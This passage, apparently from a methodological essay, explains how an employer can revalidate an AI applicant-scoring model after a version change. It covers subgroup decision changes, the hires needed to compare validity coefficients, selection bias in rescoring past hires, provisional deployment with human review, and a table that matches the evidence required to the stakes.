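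*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the same limit applies to subgroups. It is much looser for them. If 12 of the 300 applicants have a career break and the decision changes for none of the 12, the upper bound on the rate of changed decisions in that group is 22 percent.

Testing group by group also takes more data than employers may expect. If about 11.5 percent of decisions differ, as in the example, and a group's invitation rate hasn't changed, the employer needs about 1,100 applications from that group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate has moved by less than three percentage points. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* shows that a common shortcut for planning such paired comparisons gives only half the number of cases needed when two models are close.

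A margin of three percentage points would also be too wide for our employer's groups. The employer used to invite 28.5 percent of one group and 23.2 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.81. If only the second rate fell by three points, the ratio would be 0.71. To show that the ratio is still at least 0.80, the employer would need tens of thousands of applications from the second group, because the old ratio was barely above 0.80. It can't solve this with a bigger bridging study and has to keep monitoring its actual invitation rates.

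If the change in one group is clearly beyond the margin, the procedure stops, because no single cutoff can correct it, as the bank's case showed. The employer then has to find out what the new model does differently with those applications before letting it reject anyone.

### Rescoring past applicants

Equivalent decisions still don't show that the two models are equally valid, since even closely correlated scores can predict performance differently. The employer already knows how its 150 hires performed, so it can test this by having the new model score their stored applications.

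The revalidation study then has to compare the two models' validity coefficients with each other, rather than testing each against zero. With 150 people, a coefficient of 0.17 is statistically significant and one of 0.15 is not, but that is no evidence that the first model is better. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls comparing separate significance tests "malpractice". The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs the proper tests, including those for two correlations that share a criterion and come from the same people.

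As noted earlier, rescoring the same people takes far fewer hires than comparing separate groups. Suppose an employer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.25. The usual method converts each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which gives 0.310 and 0.255. With separate samples, the number of people needed in each is

n = 3 + 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)²

or about 5,360. If both models score the same people, the second term shrinks by a factor of 1 − s, where s is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. When old and new scores correlate at 0.90, s is about 0.89, and about 580 people are enough.

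| Correlation between old and new scores among the people hired | Hires needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 290 |
| 0.90 | 580 |
| 0.80 | 1,150 |
| 0.72 | 1,610 |
| Separate samples | 5,360 under each version |

As in the bank example, a correlation of 0.90 among all applicants can drop to 0.72 among hires, which nearly triples the sample size needed.

With only 150 hires, an employer would detect a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 less than a third of the time, even if the scores correlated at 0.90 among those hires. Our employer has a better chance of ruling out a large loss. If its true coefficient is still 0.25, its chance of showing that the loss is smaller than 0.10 is 86 percent when the scores correlate at 0.90 among its hires and 50 percent when they correlate at 0.72. This standard is loose, since a loss of 0.10 would be two-fifths of the coefficient, but a small employer may not be able to meet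 a stricter one.

If the data rule out an unacceptable loss, the employer can continue. If there is a clear loss, the procedure stops. If the result is inconclusive, the employer should use the new model only with the safeguards described below.

Rescoring is also limited because the old model helped choose the people in the sample. Only the new model would have invited 57 of the applicants, and nobody knows how they would have performed. Counting past rejections as failures would give the new model credit for copying the old one's mistakes. Zhao and Wei warn of a related problem with recruitment records, which don't separate how qualified people were from who was shown to whom and what each side preferred.

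The selection can also distort the comparison by exaggerating a loss of validity. Suppose the old scores correlate with performance at 0.46 among all applicants, and the new model only adds random noise, so that its scores correlate at 0.90 with the old ones. Among all applicants, its validity would be 0.41. Hires differ less in their old scores because the low scorers were rejected, so the same noise changes their ranking more. If their old scores vary half as much as applicants' scores do, the correlation with performance among hires is 0.25 for the old model and 0.18 for the new one. Selection can also hide a problem. If the new model gives high scores to a kind of weak applicant that the old one always rejected, the sample contains no such people and can't reveal the error.

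Small groups make this worse. If six of the 150 hires have a career break and the coefficient among them is 0.25, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.70 to 0.88. The employer can learn almost nothing from rescoring about whether the new model works for people with career breaks.

### Using the new version provisionally

The remaining evidence has to come from applicants whom the new model helps to choose. During the notice period, the employer could run both models and invite everyone either would select. In the example, this would add about 57 interviews per 1,000 applications. Interviewers who don't know the scores could then compare the people only the old model chose with those only the new one chose, since these are the applicants for whom the choice of model matters. With nearly 60 people in each group, they would probably detect an average difference of about half a standard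 deviation, but not a much smaller one. The results would arrive within weeks.

After the old model is gone, supervisors could read every application that scores within five points of the cutoff. That would be about 215 applications per quarter, or about 22 hours of work at six minutes each. As new hires' performance ratings come in, the employer should compare them with the new model's scores.

The employer should decide beforehand what would end the provisional use, for example a clearly worse retention rate after 90 days, or a confidence interval that lies entirely below the lowest validity coefficient it would accept. Data from the first 150 hires will be enough to detect only large differences. If the validity coefficient for those hires is 0.25, its confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.39, which would show that the new model has some validity but not that it is as good as the old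 one. If the employer checks the data every month, it also needs stricter thresholds, for the same reason as in routine monitoring.

### When models change faster than outcomes arrive

A provider may retire a model before the employer has finished studying it, as the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. One could therefore object that the employer would always be using a model provisionally.

It can avoid this by slowing the changes down, either by keeping the old version until the shutdown date or by running an open-weight model on its own machines for as long as it likes. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees named the risk of undesirable changes as a main reason why organizations typically don't retrain their systems. But a frozen model doesn't improve, running one takes money and technical staff, and the applicants or the job can still change.

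The employer can also suspend automated decisions and have people read the applications, which would take about 100 hours a quarter at six minutes each. It would still need evidence that these readers make good decisions. But an employer of this size can manage that workload, so a shutdown date is a poor reason to let an untested model reject people.

If the employer keeps each application and the later performance ratings, it can also use them to test any future model without waiting for new outcomes. At 150 hires a quarter, it would have 600 hires with a full year of ratings after two years, and each new model could score all of their applications in an afternoon. The records are more informative if several models, and sometimes people, chose the hires. However, the employer has to be allowed to keep the records, and older ones become less useful as the job changes.

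Small losses can add up over repeated replacements. If each new model's coefficient may be up to 0.05 lower than the last one's, the coefficient could fall from 0.25 to 0.10 over three replacements without any of them exceeding the margin. The employer should therefore also compare each new model with the original, using the original model's stored scores.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes and the change

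An employer doesn't need every step for every change. The table gives a reasoned proposal for which steps to require. The stakes are higher if the score alone can reject someone than if a person reads every application that the model would reject.

| Result of the first checks | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving change, no detectable effect on scores | Record it and keep monitoring | Also compare decisions on 300 cases, with extra cases from small groups |
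| Serving change that moves scores | Bridging study; reset the cutoff if needed | Also rescore past hires |
| New model, similar ranking | Bridging study and new cutoff | Also rescore past hires, then use provisionally |
| New model, clearly different ranking | Also rescore past hires, then use provisionally | People decide until rescoring and interviews support the new model; then use provisionally |

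Human review makes a model change less risky only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the score. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in an hour isn't reading the applications. An employer with fewer than about 100 past hires also learns little from rescoring them, so it should rely more on human decisions or on evidence pooled with similar employers.

Researchers have tested some parts of revalidation. Xu and Wu's experiment supports running each model more than once, because a single run per model could not have confirmed any of the 457 reliable changes they found. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two later pairs of hosted models. A larger pool confirmed the diagnosis for one pair, but they have not tried the procedure on an organization's actual model replacement.

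No study has tested the whole sequence, the margins used here, or the division by stakes. We also don't know how often a model that passes a bridging study predicts performance less well than the one it replaced. To find out, researchers would have to follow employers through real replacements, record whether each new model passed before the switch, and compare that result with the validity coefficient a year or more later. If each employer hired 150 people under each version, researchers would need about 36 employers to detect an average fall in the coefficient from 0.30 to 0.25 using only data on new hires.
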